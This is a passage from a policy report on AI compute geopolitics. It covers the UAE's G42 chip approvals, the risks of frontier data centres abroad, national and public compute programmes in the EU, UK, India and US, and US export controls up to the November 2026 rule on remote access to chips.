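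Under a condition in the July rule's preamble, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS does not define a US company, and export control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language. Incorporating in a US state might be enough. BIS might instead expect the sale of a majority stake to an American company, which G42 has reportedly discussed, or a separate US-controlled board for the most sensitive parts of the business.

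The condition does not appear in the rule's new list of approved recipients. Under a note there, the approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice. On that wording, even if G42 became American, it would still need notice from BIS to keep its approval.

EnterpriseAM reports several guesses about the motive. BIS may want a checkpoint in case chips reach China, or something to trade in wider negotiations. The administration may also want a stake in G42, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. One of G42's main products is "sovereign AI", which promises customers control over their own data. American ownership would hurt that product because US investigators with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure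 the companies.

The rule cites controls on diversion as a reason for favouring the UAE, along with the country's help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Critics suspect that Emirati investment in a Trump family business also played a part. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal, and Democratic lawmakers have asked whether this influenced the chip approvals.

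Saudi Arabia has been treated less favourably than the UAE, though the two began on equal terms. In 2025 Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, won approval for up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents, the same as G42. Humain still depends on a licence that US officials can revoke for a particular product or user. Park told EnterpriseAM that closer defence ties and the presence of a BIS export control officer in the UAE help explain its advantage. Ties to China explain less, since Emirati state funds still invest in China and Huawei has run a cloud business in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. Humain's approval has evidently not displaced Huawei there.

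### The risks of moving frontier training abroad

The think tank Brookings set out the main objection in August 2026, in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Brookings accepts that companies will build abroad and that some of this is useful. It is concerned about sites that develop frontier models, through training or through the inference that researchers use in their work, because one such building holds so much value that losing it could quickly become a strategic setback.

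Foreign spies or insiders could steal chips and model weights, sabotage the site, or gain hidden access that lets them watch or alter the models. Any of these could help China catch up. The host government's laws may also let officials demand data or order changes to how the site runs. Brookings notes that even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that do not always fit US interests.

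Dependence builds up more slowly. Once a large part of US AI capacity is in another country, moving it would be slow and expensive, and the host could exploit this in a dispute. Brookings draws an imperfect comparison with Taiwan's chip factories and adds that the United States might have to make new commitments to defend the sites. The sites could also be attacked, as Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were in March 2026, and no agreement with the host can guarantee their physical safety.

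Brookings offers few remedies so far. Against attack, it lists reinforced or underground buildings, drone jamming and air defence, but these are expensive and may fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones. For the other risks, it mentions technical, contractual and diplomatic measures without recommending any. It proposes that governments decide which work can go to which country based on the type of computing, who runs the site, and the host country's laws and political alignment.

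Inference works better close to users, but developers can train a model almost anywhere, so they can keep training, the riskiest work, at home. However, training needs the largest concentrations of power, which are the hardest to find there.

The strongest argument from supporters of the UAE agreement concerns protection against theft. G42's data centres use only Western hardware, encrypt the computing systems and keep them physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment, according to Semafor. Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, told the Aspen Security Forum that even after the July rule the company would apply the safeguards it had designed with US government advice, The National reported. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised a further G42 plan to track chips cryptographically and verify their users. He told Congress that the plan could give American policymakers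 "total transparency" about who uses the clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). These assurances come from G42 or from officials who favour the agreement, and the tracking scheme was voluntary and only a plan when Helberg spoke.

G42's record also supports the claim that access to American technology gives Washington leverage. The company cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, while US lawmakers were scrutinising those ties, and later won export licences and a partnership with Microsoft. An important buyer changed suppliers in this case, and there is no evidence yet that the exports programme has led one to do the same.

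Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is making itself an integral part of America's computing network, with "a genuine lock-in effect". He takes this dependence as a sign that the relationship will last, but Brookings fears it. Emirati investors also hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which gives Washington another reason to keep supplying chips. On the risk of attack, Soliman replies that Ukraine has kept building computing infrastructure throughout a war. None of these replies addresses the possibility that Emirati authorities might one day demand access to a site.

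Brookings plans to publish its full framework over the nine months to May 2027. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April, so BIS will probably have to decide about them before the framework is complete.

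## The case for national capacity and public access to compute

Many governments want computing capacity that no foreign official can switch off. A state that rents all its compute from abroad can lose it in a dispute, or find that another government's orders override its own. Even a data centre on home soil can depend on a foreign government, as the UAE's campus will, because officials in Washington decide whether G42 can keep importing chips for it. Other supporters of public capacity worry more about AI companies than about foreign states. They argue that researchers and regulators cannot check the leading companies' models properly without machines that those companies do not control.

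The arguments for national capacity and public access call for different sites. A government that could lose access to foreign compute needs enough capacity under its own jurisdiction to keep essential services running. Safety researchers need much less and could use a cluster in a friendly country.

### How a state can lose access

Export controls, sanctions and the concentration of cloud platforms have already shown that outsiders can restrict access to compute, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). How quickly a restriction does harm depends on whether the state rents its compute or owns the hardware. If its ministries run on a foreign cloud, the provider's home government can order the provider to stop the service, and the ministries lose it immediately. If the state owns the building and the chips, a ban on new chips does harm only as the old ones wear out or become outdated,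 so domestic ownership mainly delays the harm.

A state can also lose authority while keeping its access to compute. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that companies and foreign governments can ignore a country's AI rules when it has no compute to fall back on. A regulator's threat to ban a provider has little effect if hospitals and tax offices have no alternative. For countries that cannot afford a whole supply chain, the paper recommends a small amount of pooled compute, enough to make their dependence reversible.

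### What "sovereign" can mean

Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities break compute sovereignty into three levels in a study that circulates in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). They look at how much AI compute stands on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. Whose law reaches the site is a further question, and each level affects the answer:

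- The host country's courts and police have authority over a building on its territory.
- The operator's home government can give orders to the company even when the building is abroad. China, like the United States, can compel its companies to hand over data stored in other countries.
- The chip supplier's government can refuse export licences for the next generation of hardware.

Few countries get past the first level. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres. Only 132 of these regions had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had the infrastructure to train AI.

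CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that states can seek sovereignty in some layers of AI technology and stay dependent in others, and that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly. Banning foreign cloud providers can damage innovation and trade, especially in smaller economies, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper that discusses India's position.

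### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how far locally sited compute falls short of local control. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each country, then traced the results to news articles, government announcements and industry reports and checked every entry by hand. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

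The team counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service there. Few projects disclose their chips, so the team used investment as a rough stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic companies elsewhere | 10% | 11% | 19% |
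| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run fewer than one in five projects, but these tend to be the largest. US companies took part as owners, funders, hardware suppliers or in other roles in projects that account for 68% of all investment and 93% of AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used US designs.

Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%, which is the sum of the US and Chinese rows. But Chinese companies working outside China account for only 1%, so the figure should be nearer 49%. The 36% of investment with no known operator matters more, because the US share could be anywhere from 48%, if US companies run none of it, to 84%, if they run all of it. Among projects with a known operator, US companies account for about 75% of investment.

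The paper also estimates how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some authority over. It takes a market research firm's figure that 54% of capacity is in the United States and adds 48% of the rest: 54% + (48% × 46%) ≈ 76%. This assumes that the sample is typical of the world outside the United States. Public information on Chinese data centres is scarce, so 76% may well be too high, as the paper acknowledges.

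A legal claim over a data centre is also weaker than control of it. To shut off a data centre in France through its American operator, the US government would need the company to obey, perhaps against a French order to keep running. Given the results, "sovereign" is still a poor description of a site unless the speaker says which level they mean. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI market sovereignty products, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these increase domestic control in some respects but often just change the form of a customer's dependence.

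### The EU's factories and gigafactories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European Union's supercomputing body, is setting up 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and small companies access to supercomputers and free support. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In July 2026 EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), gives technological leadership, resilience and strategic autonomy as reasons.

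EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) define sovereignty as the Union's ability to "master key technologies and maintain autonomous control and oversight" over a gigafactory. The rules are strict about who runs the site:

- European owners must control the lead company. Officials look beyond majority ownership to vetoes, golden shares, board seats and financial or commercial ties.
- The operator's own qualified staff must do the critical work inside the EU.
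- Operational data must stay in the EU, out of reach of foreign courts and security agencies in practice as well as on paper.
- A public governance body must approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might threaten the Union's security or autonomy.

One large exception allows a US cloud company to become an "anchor customer", which rents part of a gigafactory and resells it. The company's services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions, though its users must still go through screening. In March, KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, had asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium dominated by non-European cloud providers. The control rule meets much of that request, but a gigafactory could still depend on one American customer for most of its income.

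Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said in December 2025 that the Union could not yet develop or make the chips for its AI gigafactories and planned to buy them from outside (Orru, 2025, *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*). Bidders must plan for European-controlled software within four years of opening, but the tender only encourages them to consider European chips. A gigafactory would therefore be on European territory, run by a European operator and mostly subject to European law, but its supply of new processors would depend on US export policy.

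Public money covers a minority of the cost. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to need at least €4–5 billion, and the EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of computing equipment. Member states must at least match that. In return, public bodies get computing time, and the owners sell the rest. The EU plans to contribute €5 billion in total but has firmly committed only €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

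The timetable for the gigafactories has slipped repeatedly. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion for them in February 2025. By June, companies and public bodies had submitted 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). In December, Virkkunen expected the tender to open in January or February and finish by summer. It opened on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November.

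On 22 October, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that nobody had yet bid and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. A lack of bids weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts often submit late. Government funding seems to be part of the problem. In November, EuroHPC gave bidders for the four medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the three large sites now have until 30 December, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. EuroHPC still plans to choose winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to be running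 within 18 months.

### Other public programmes

Britain has less capacity than the EU plans to build, but its machines are already running. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers for researchers and smaller companies. The largest, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 chips from the American company Nvidia and is operated in Britain by the University of Bristol. The government will have spent about £350 million on Isambard-AI and a smaller Cambridge machine, Dawn, by 2030, and has promised another £1 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by then, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The reasons given in that guidance are economic growth and a shortage of public compute. Security appears in some individual calls for applications, such as one in June 2025 that made defence and national security a priority alongside biology, materials and fundamental AI research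 (*Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025)).

India's government instead subsidises time on chips that private providers own. The subsidies are part of the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024 and presented partly as a matter of "tech sovereignty". The approach gets capacity to users quickly, but leaves the state dependent on the providers as well as on foreign chip designers.

The US National Science Foundation began running the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The resource combines government supercomputers with computing time and credits donated by companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Its first call for proposals favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which is unusual among these programmes. But researchers who use donated credits to study AI still depend on the industry's goodwill. The Genesis Mission has since become the larger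 federal effort to give scientists access to AI.

California's programme, CalCompute, exists mainly in law. The state's 2025 frontier AI act, SB 53, creates a consortium to design a public cloud cluster for safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI, if the legislature provides the money.

| Programme | Size | Main stated reasons | Users | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | 19 factories; largest machine about 24,000 H100-equivalents | Innovation, technological independence | Researchers, public bodies, companies | JUPITER and other machines running |
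| EU gigafactories | Up to seven, with at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents each when complete | Sovereignty, resilience, competitiveness | Same groups, plus large commercial customers | Tender open |
| UK AIRR | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel chips at two sites | Shortage of public compute, growth | UK researchers and companies | Running; twentyfold growth due by 2030 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Wider access, "tech sovereignty" | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | Running through private providers |
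| US research resource | Pooled and donated time | Wider access to AI research | US researchers and teachers | Pilot since 2024 |
| CalCompute | Not fixed | Safe and equitable AI, wider access | Not fixed | Design due by January 2027 |

### How Britain shares out its compute

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, ran a large allocation round in the summer of 2026. UKRI's *AI open access call* sets out the procedure:

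1. Researchers and developers in UK universities, companies, public bodies and other organisations may apply for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI. One GPU hour is the use of one chip for one hour. Projects last six or twelve months and receive no cash.
2. Companies must put in money of their own. Compute may make up 70% of the cost of a small company's industrial research, but only 35% when a medium-sized company is developing something closer to market.
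3. UKRI checks that the applicant and the topic are eligible.
4. Applicants then review each other. Each receives up to five proposals from a separate pool, so a harsh score cannot improve the reviewer's own ranking. UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline.
5. Reviewers judge ambition, fit with the priority areas, the need for more compute, and ethics and responsible research.
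6. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets compute first, and the middle tier shares what is left. Where there is too little for all the proposals in a tier, UKRI chooses partly by lottery.
7. UKRI and the government's science department make the final decision.

Security plays a small part in the application process. The form has a section on "trusted research and innovation", UKRI's term for managing the risks of working with foreign partners, but reviewers do not score it. The guidance lists no security clearance among the requirements. These checks are much lighter than the screening the EU wants for gigafactories.

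The call also reserves no compute for AI safety. Its six priority areas are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A safety team could try to apply under AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms, but it would compete with all the other applicants in that area. The government's separate route for start-ups does list "trust & assurance" as a focus, along with dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Sovereign AI, the government unit that runs this route, says the first criterion is relevance to the UK's strategic capability.

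The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is better placed. When ministers launched it in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, they promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Under UKRI's guidance, officials can pause other users to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", though the guidance does not name the institute or specify how often this happens.

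The call offered 8 million GPU hours in total, about 17% of the roughly 48 million that Isambard-AI could supply in a year of continuous use. That is enough for five projects of the largest size, or 160 of the smallest. In three months, more than 200 start-ups asked for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), which is more than the whole machine could supply in a year. Applicants tend to ask for more when compute is free, so the true need is probably smaller.

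### Are public clusters too small?

Critics say none of this matters at the frontier. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the EU's combined public and private package with the more than $600 billion that large US technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026, and says Europe's investment could be "a drop in the bucket". The gap in annual spending is more than twentyfold, because Europe would spend its €30 billion over several years.

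Comparing chips gives a similar result. If all seven gigafactories reached their minimum full size, together they would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of what Colossus 2 has now. Isambard-AI has less than 0.5% of Colossus 2's total. Under the assumptions used earlier, the gigawatt site takes about four days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while Isambard-AI would take a year and a half.

Europe could train a large model in about a month on a single gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though probably not one that matched the leading models by the time the site opened. Public users might also struggle to get the whole site for a month. For very heavy jobs, the tender requires the operator to give them one undivided block only "on a best-efforts basis".

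Colossus 2 is too high a standard for judging whether a country is protected against a cut-off. A government that loses access to American services needs to run adequate models for its essential users, and can do that without training a frontier model. None of these programmes has published an estimate of how much compute running those models would take, so it is hard to judge whether the planned sites are large enough.

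### A CERN for AI

Some supporters of public compute accept the point about scale and propose a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. About two dozen member states share the cost of CERN's machines, which few could justify alone. In a "CERN for AI", governments would jointly pay for a frontier-sized cluster, hire the researchers and set the priorities. Under modest versions of the proposal, the laboratory would concentrate on safety research and models for public use. Under the most ambitious versions, member states would also forbid frontier training anywhere else, so that the laboratory replaced the race between companies.

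The gigafactories would only slightly resemble CERN, although von der Leyen compared them to a CERN for AI when she announced them. They would be up to seven separate projects, mostly privately owned, with governments as customers.

An AI laboratory of this kind would be harder to run than CERN. It could not publish the weights of a dangerous model, as physicists publish their results, without giving the model to everyone. Its members would have to replace the AI chips, their largest expense, repeatedly, while an accelerator can serve for decades. The host country would gain power over the other members. The United States has little reason to join on equal terms because it has most of the world's AI compute, but the laboratory would need US chips.

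Members would also compete for time on the machine, because an hour used by one team is unavailable to the others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom to this problem. Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had shared successfully for generations. These communities tended to have clear membership, rules that users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that rose with the offence. Before the laboratory opened, states would have to agree on all of these and on who could inspect its most sensitive work.

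### How much compute safety work needs

The other reply to the size objection is that much safety research doesn't need a frontier-sized cluster. An evaluation tests what a finished model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack. Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to learn how it produces its outputs. Both mostly involve running a model, which Sastry and colleagues estimate takes a few dozen chips rather than thousands. The smallest award in UKRI's summer call, 50,000 GPU hours, would run 24 chips for 12 weeks. The largest would run 160 chips for a year, enough to run several copies of a model at once.

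Some safety research needs more compute. To find out whether a new training method produces a safer model, researchers have to train a model with it, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Long tests of AI agents, repeated thousands of times, also use a lot. Public clusters can support this research up to a certain size, but only AI companies can do it beyond that.

Lack of access to models limits many of these projects more than lack of chips does. Interpretability research requires a model's weights, and the leading US companies don't release the weights of their strongest models. An outside team with a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI can study the internals of a model whose developer has published the weights, but for other models it needs the company's agreement or a law that compels access.

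## The case for denying compute to rivals through export controls

The EU's gigafactories and India's subsidised chips depend on hardware that officials in Washington can refuse to supply. US export controls use the same dependence against rivals, above all China. Supporters of the controls reason as follows:

1. A handful of companies design and make the most advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them, and nearly all are in the United States or in countries that cooperate with it.
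2. Governments that act together can therefore keep the chips from a rival.
3. The rival cannot build an equal supply chain for years.
4. With less compute, its developers train weaker models and run fewer copies of them.
5. Its armed forces and intelligence services then gain less from AI.

Premise 1 is well supported, since TSMC, ASML and Nvidia each dominate their part of the chain. US law also covers chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under US export controls if it is the direct product of certain US technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American tools can therefore need a US licence to be shipped to China.

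Premise 5 is weaker than it looks, because an army can probably find the few dozen chips needed to run one copy of a finished model. The controls instead limit how large a model a country can train and how many copies it can run at once. Their military value depends on whether the most important military uses need large models or many copies.

### From October 2022 to October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They covered the chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. BIS said the controls were meant to hinder China's development of advanced weapons, its military planning and logistics, and its human rights abuses (Mondaq, *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, 2022). BIS left older generations of chips mostly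 unrestricted.

The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, chips for the Chinese market with slower connections but almost the same computing speed for AI work. Chinese companies legally bought them in large numbers.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It replaced the connection test with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon. This also catches small chips that fall below the main TPP limit but could together do the work of a large one. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "grey zone" of weaker chips that exporters could sell only after notifying BIS. It also reports that BIS extended the licence requirement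 to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them.

The 2023 rule also required a licence to send chips to any country if they were "for" a restricted-country company, so shipments to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed one too. It was unclear whether the rule also covered a Singaporean data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese company, and the question became important three years later.

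### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the distribution of AI chips across the whole world. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* sets out the main parts, which worked together:

- Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with easier terms for 18 "Tier 1" countries, all close partners.
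- Most other countries would get a national allocation, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027 under the basic terms. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would stay under the existing restrictions.
- Data centre operators could apply for approval in advance. Operators with "universal" approval could build in many countries but had to limit how much of their AI computing power they placed in each region. Those with "national" approval could build in one country, up to a cap. Both had to meet security conditions.
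- Small orders needed no licence, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.
- A new control would cover the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them.

The caps were meant to keep frontier training in the United States and a few partner countries, and the weights control would have stopped companies from exporting the trained models. But the rule also limited how much AI hardware countries outside Tier 1, such as India and Switzerland, could buy. Industry and several partner governments protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

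BIS kept the older controls on China and replaced the worldwide system with warnings. It told exporters to treat it as a red flag if a data centre anywhere used their chips to train models for a company headquartered in China, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model risked being added to the Entity List of organisations that US exporters need a licence to supply. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating US export rules.

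BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule but removed the control on model weights. That control had never been enforced, so the repeal changed nothing in practice. But it left an odd gap, because officials now regulate the rental of fairly small numbers of chips but have no dedicated export control on the finished models that much larger numbers produce.

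### Selling the H200 to China

The US had meanwhile loosened its controls on direct sales. Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, gave the change legal form. Until then, officials had refused licences for such chips by default. They now decide case by case for chips up to roughly the H200's class, but still refuse by default for faster ones, such as Nvidia's B200.

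An applicant has to meet several conditions, which the U.S. Department of Commerce lists in the rule:

- Customers in the United States must have enough supply, and production for China must not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips must not go to prohibited users or military uses.
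- The buyer must check its own customers rigorously, so that no unauthorised party can use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

These conditions protect American buyers better than they limit China. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s in the United States, it can sell half a million to China, and it does not have to show that China would otherwise lack the compute. The check on military use relies on the Chinese buyer's own screening, which US officials have limited means of verifying inside China.

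By May 2026, BIS had approved licences for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had shipped. To ship them all under the 50% cap, the two companies would have to sell at least 1.76 million of the same products in the US. The licences cover a lot of compute for a policy meant to deny it. If all the chips were as fast as the H200, they would provide about 60% as much compute as Colossus 2, measured in H100-equivalents.

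The missing shipments have more than one possible explanation, because a licence does not oblige anyone to buy and Beijing also decides what Chinese companies may import. So it would be wrong to count the 880,000 as compute that China has, or to assume that US controls kept them out.

### The rule on remote access

The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips as new data centres there rented computing time to customers in China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled onward, but renting out computing time seemed to be legal.

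The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been the main source of that belief. According to WilmerHale, it had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS changed course with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS released the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November.

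At the centre is a new end-use control, which triggers a licence requirement because of what an item will be used for. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, was among the first to report on it. The accompanying summary refers to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations", but the control covers data centres in any foreign country. What matters is whom they serve. A supplier has to work through these questions:

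1. **Is the item covered?** The control applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.
2. **Is it going to a data centre outside the United States?** The rule does not cover rental from a data centre on US soil, because nobody has exported the chips.
3. **Does the data centre serve restricted-country companies?** The restricted countries are the 22 under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and the rule treats Macau in the same way.
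4. **How much compute do those customers get?** The trigger is access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, the sum for all the controlled chips involved.
5. **Does the supplier know this?** In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability.

If the answers are yes and the compute exceeds the limit, the supplier needs a licence. Officials decide case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

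#### Adding up the compute

An operator cannot escape the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Data centres count as one if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the only link between them is digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the capacity that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

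The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit at each one. BIS could argue that the ten clusters had become linked if the company joined them to train a single model, but that argument would be harder to make if the company used them separately to run trained models.

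BIS also announced that it now interprets the 2023 rule to mean that chips are "for" a restricted-country company if that company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of the site's total compute. This test has no minimum size, so it can cover a small site that the 12 million limit does not. The table shows how the test and the limit would apply if one Chinese company rented H100s at a single foreign site.

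| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 2023 rule, as BIS now reads it |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | Neither |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | New rule |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% | Both |

BIS says the 2023 rule has always had this meaning, so companies that rented out chips believing it was legal may have been breaking the law for three years. The agency advises these companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with its earlier advice on computing services.

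#### Customers behind customers

The control covers compute supplied "to or for" a restricted-country company. BIS explains in the preamble that "for" includes indirect access. Holland & Knight quote the example of a data centre customer from outside the restricted countries that trains a model for a restricted-country company or provides models to one. Read literally, "provides models" could cover a developer in Singapore that rents a large cluster and sells a business in Shanghai access to its model. BIS may not intend to go that far, but a cautious supplier has to ask whether its customers do this.

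Suppliers must therefore screen the data centre they are selling to and obtain the results of its know-your-customer checks on who its customers are and who owns them. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a spin-off.

If the data centre's operator refuses to provide enough information, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. This reverses the usual incentive to ask few questions, because ignorance no longer protects the supplier. It also creates a problem for operators, whose customers may have contracts or local privacy laws that prevent disclosure.

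#### After delivery

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks, and two years later rents most of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within the country. The owner or operator now needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and was not involved in the original import. Suppliers who ship chips without a licence must tell recipients about this obligation.

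Foreign-made products often fall outside US export law if American parts make up only a small share of their value. The rule also removes this exemption for any company that knows its server will be used for restricted access.

Data centres that already provided "significant" compute to restricted-country companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if officials are slow. Those that miss it "face future export restrictions", a looser threat than an order to stop. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS probably means the 12 million limit.

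The public comment period lasts 60 days. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the deadline as 18 January 2027, while Morrison Foerster and the National Law Review give 19 January. The two dates probably differ because the sixtieth day falls on Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a federal holiday.

#### Shopping and video recommendations

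The rule exempts compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content based on what users have done before. A Chinese shopping site can keep renting a large foreign cluster to choose which products to show its customers. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption does not cover anything designed or used to generate new content, and suppliers must file a report with BIS to rely on the exemption.

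The exemption looks like the easiest part of the rule to abuse. It requires exclusive use, but the same chip can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. A supplier in California can hardly check for this, so it will have to rely on the data centre's operator, who may also see little of what the customer runs.

### Five more countries and the chip designers

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of their intended use. It considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips reach users or countries they were not licensed for. Officials will look at how well each country runs its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The commerce secretary can add other countries. BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions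 or a lower status in the export control system.

Recipients headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt from this requirement, but their suppliers have to send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. So Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. Both need a licence if they will give restricted-country companies more than 12 million TPP, because the end-use control doesn't exempt American operators.

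The arrangement is convenient for US officials, who have more legal power over Microsoft than over a Malaysian company. It also gives US cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Governments that want sovereign compute hoped to reduce their dependence on US companies, so the arrangement could make them more receptive to a Chinese supplier.

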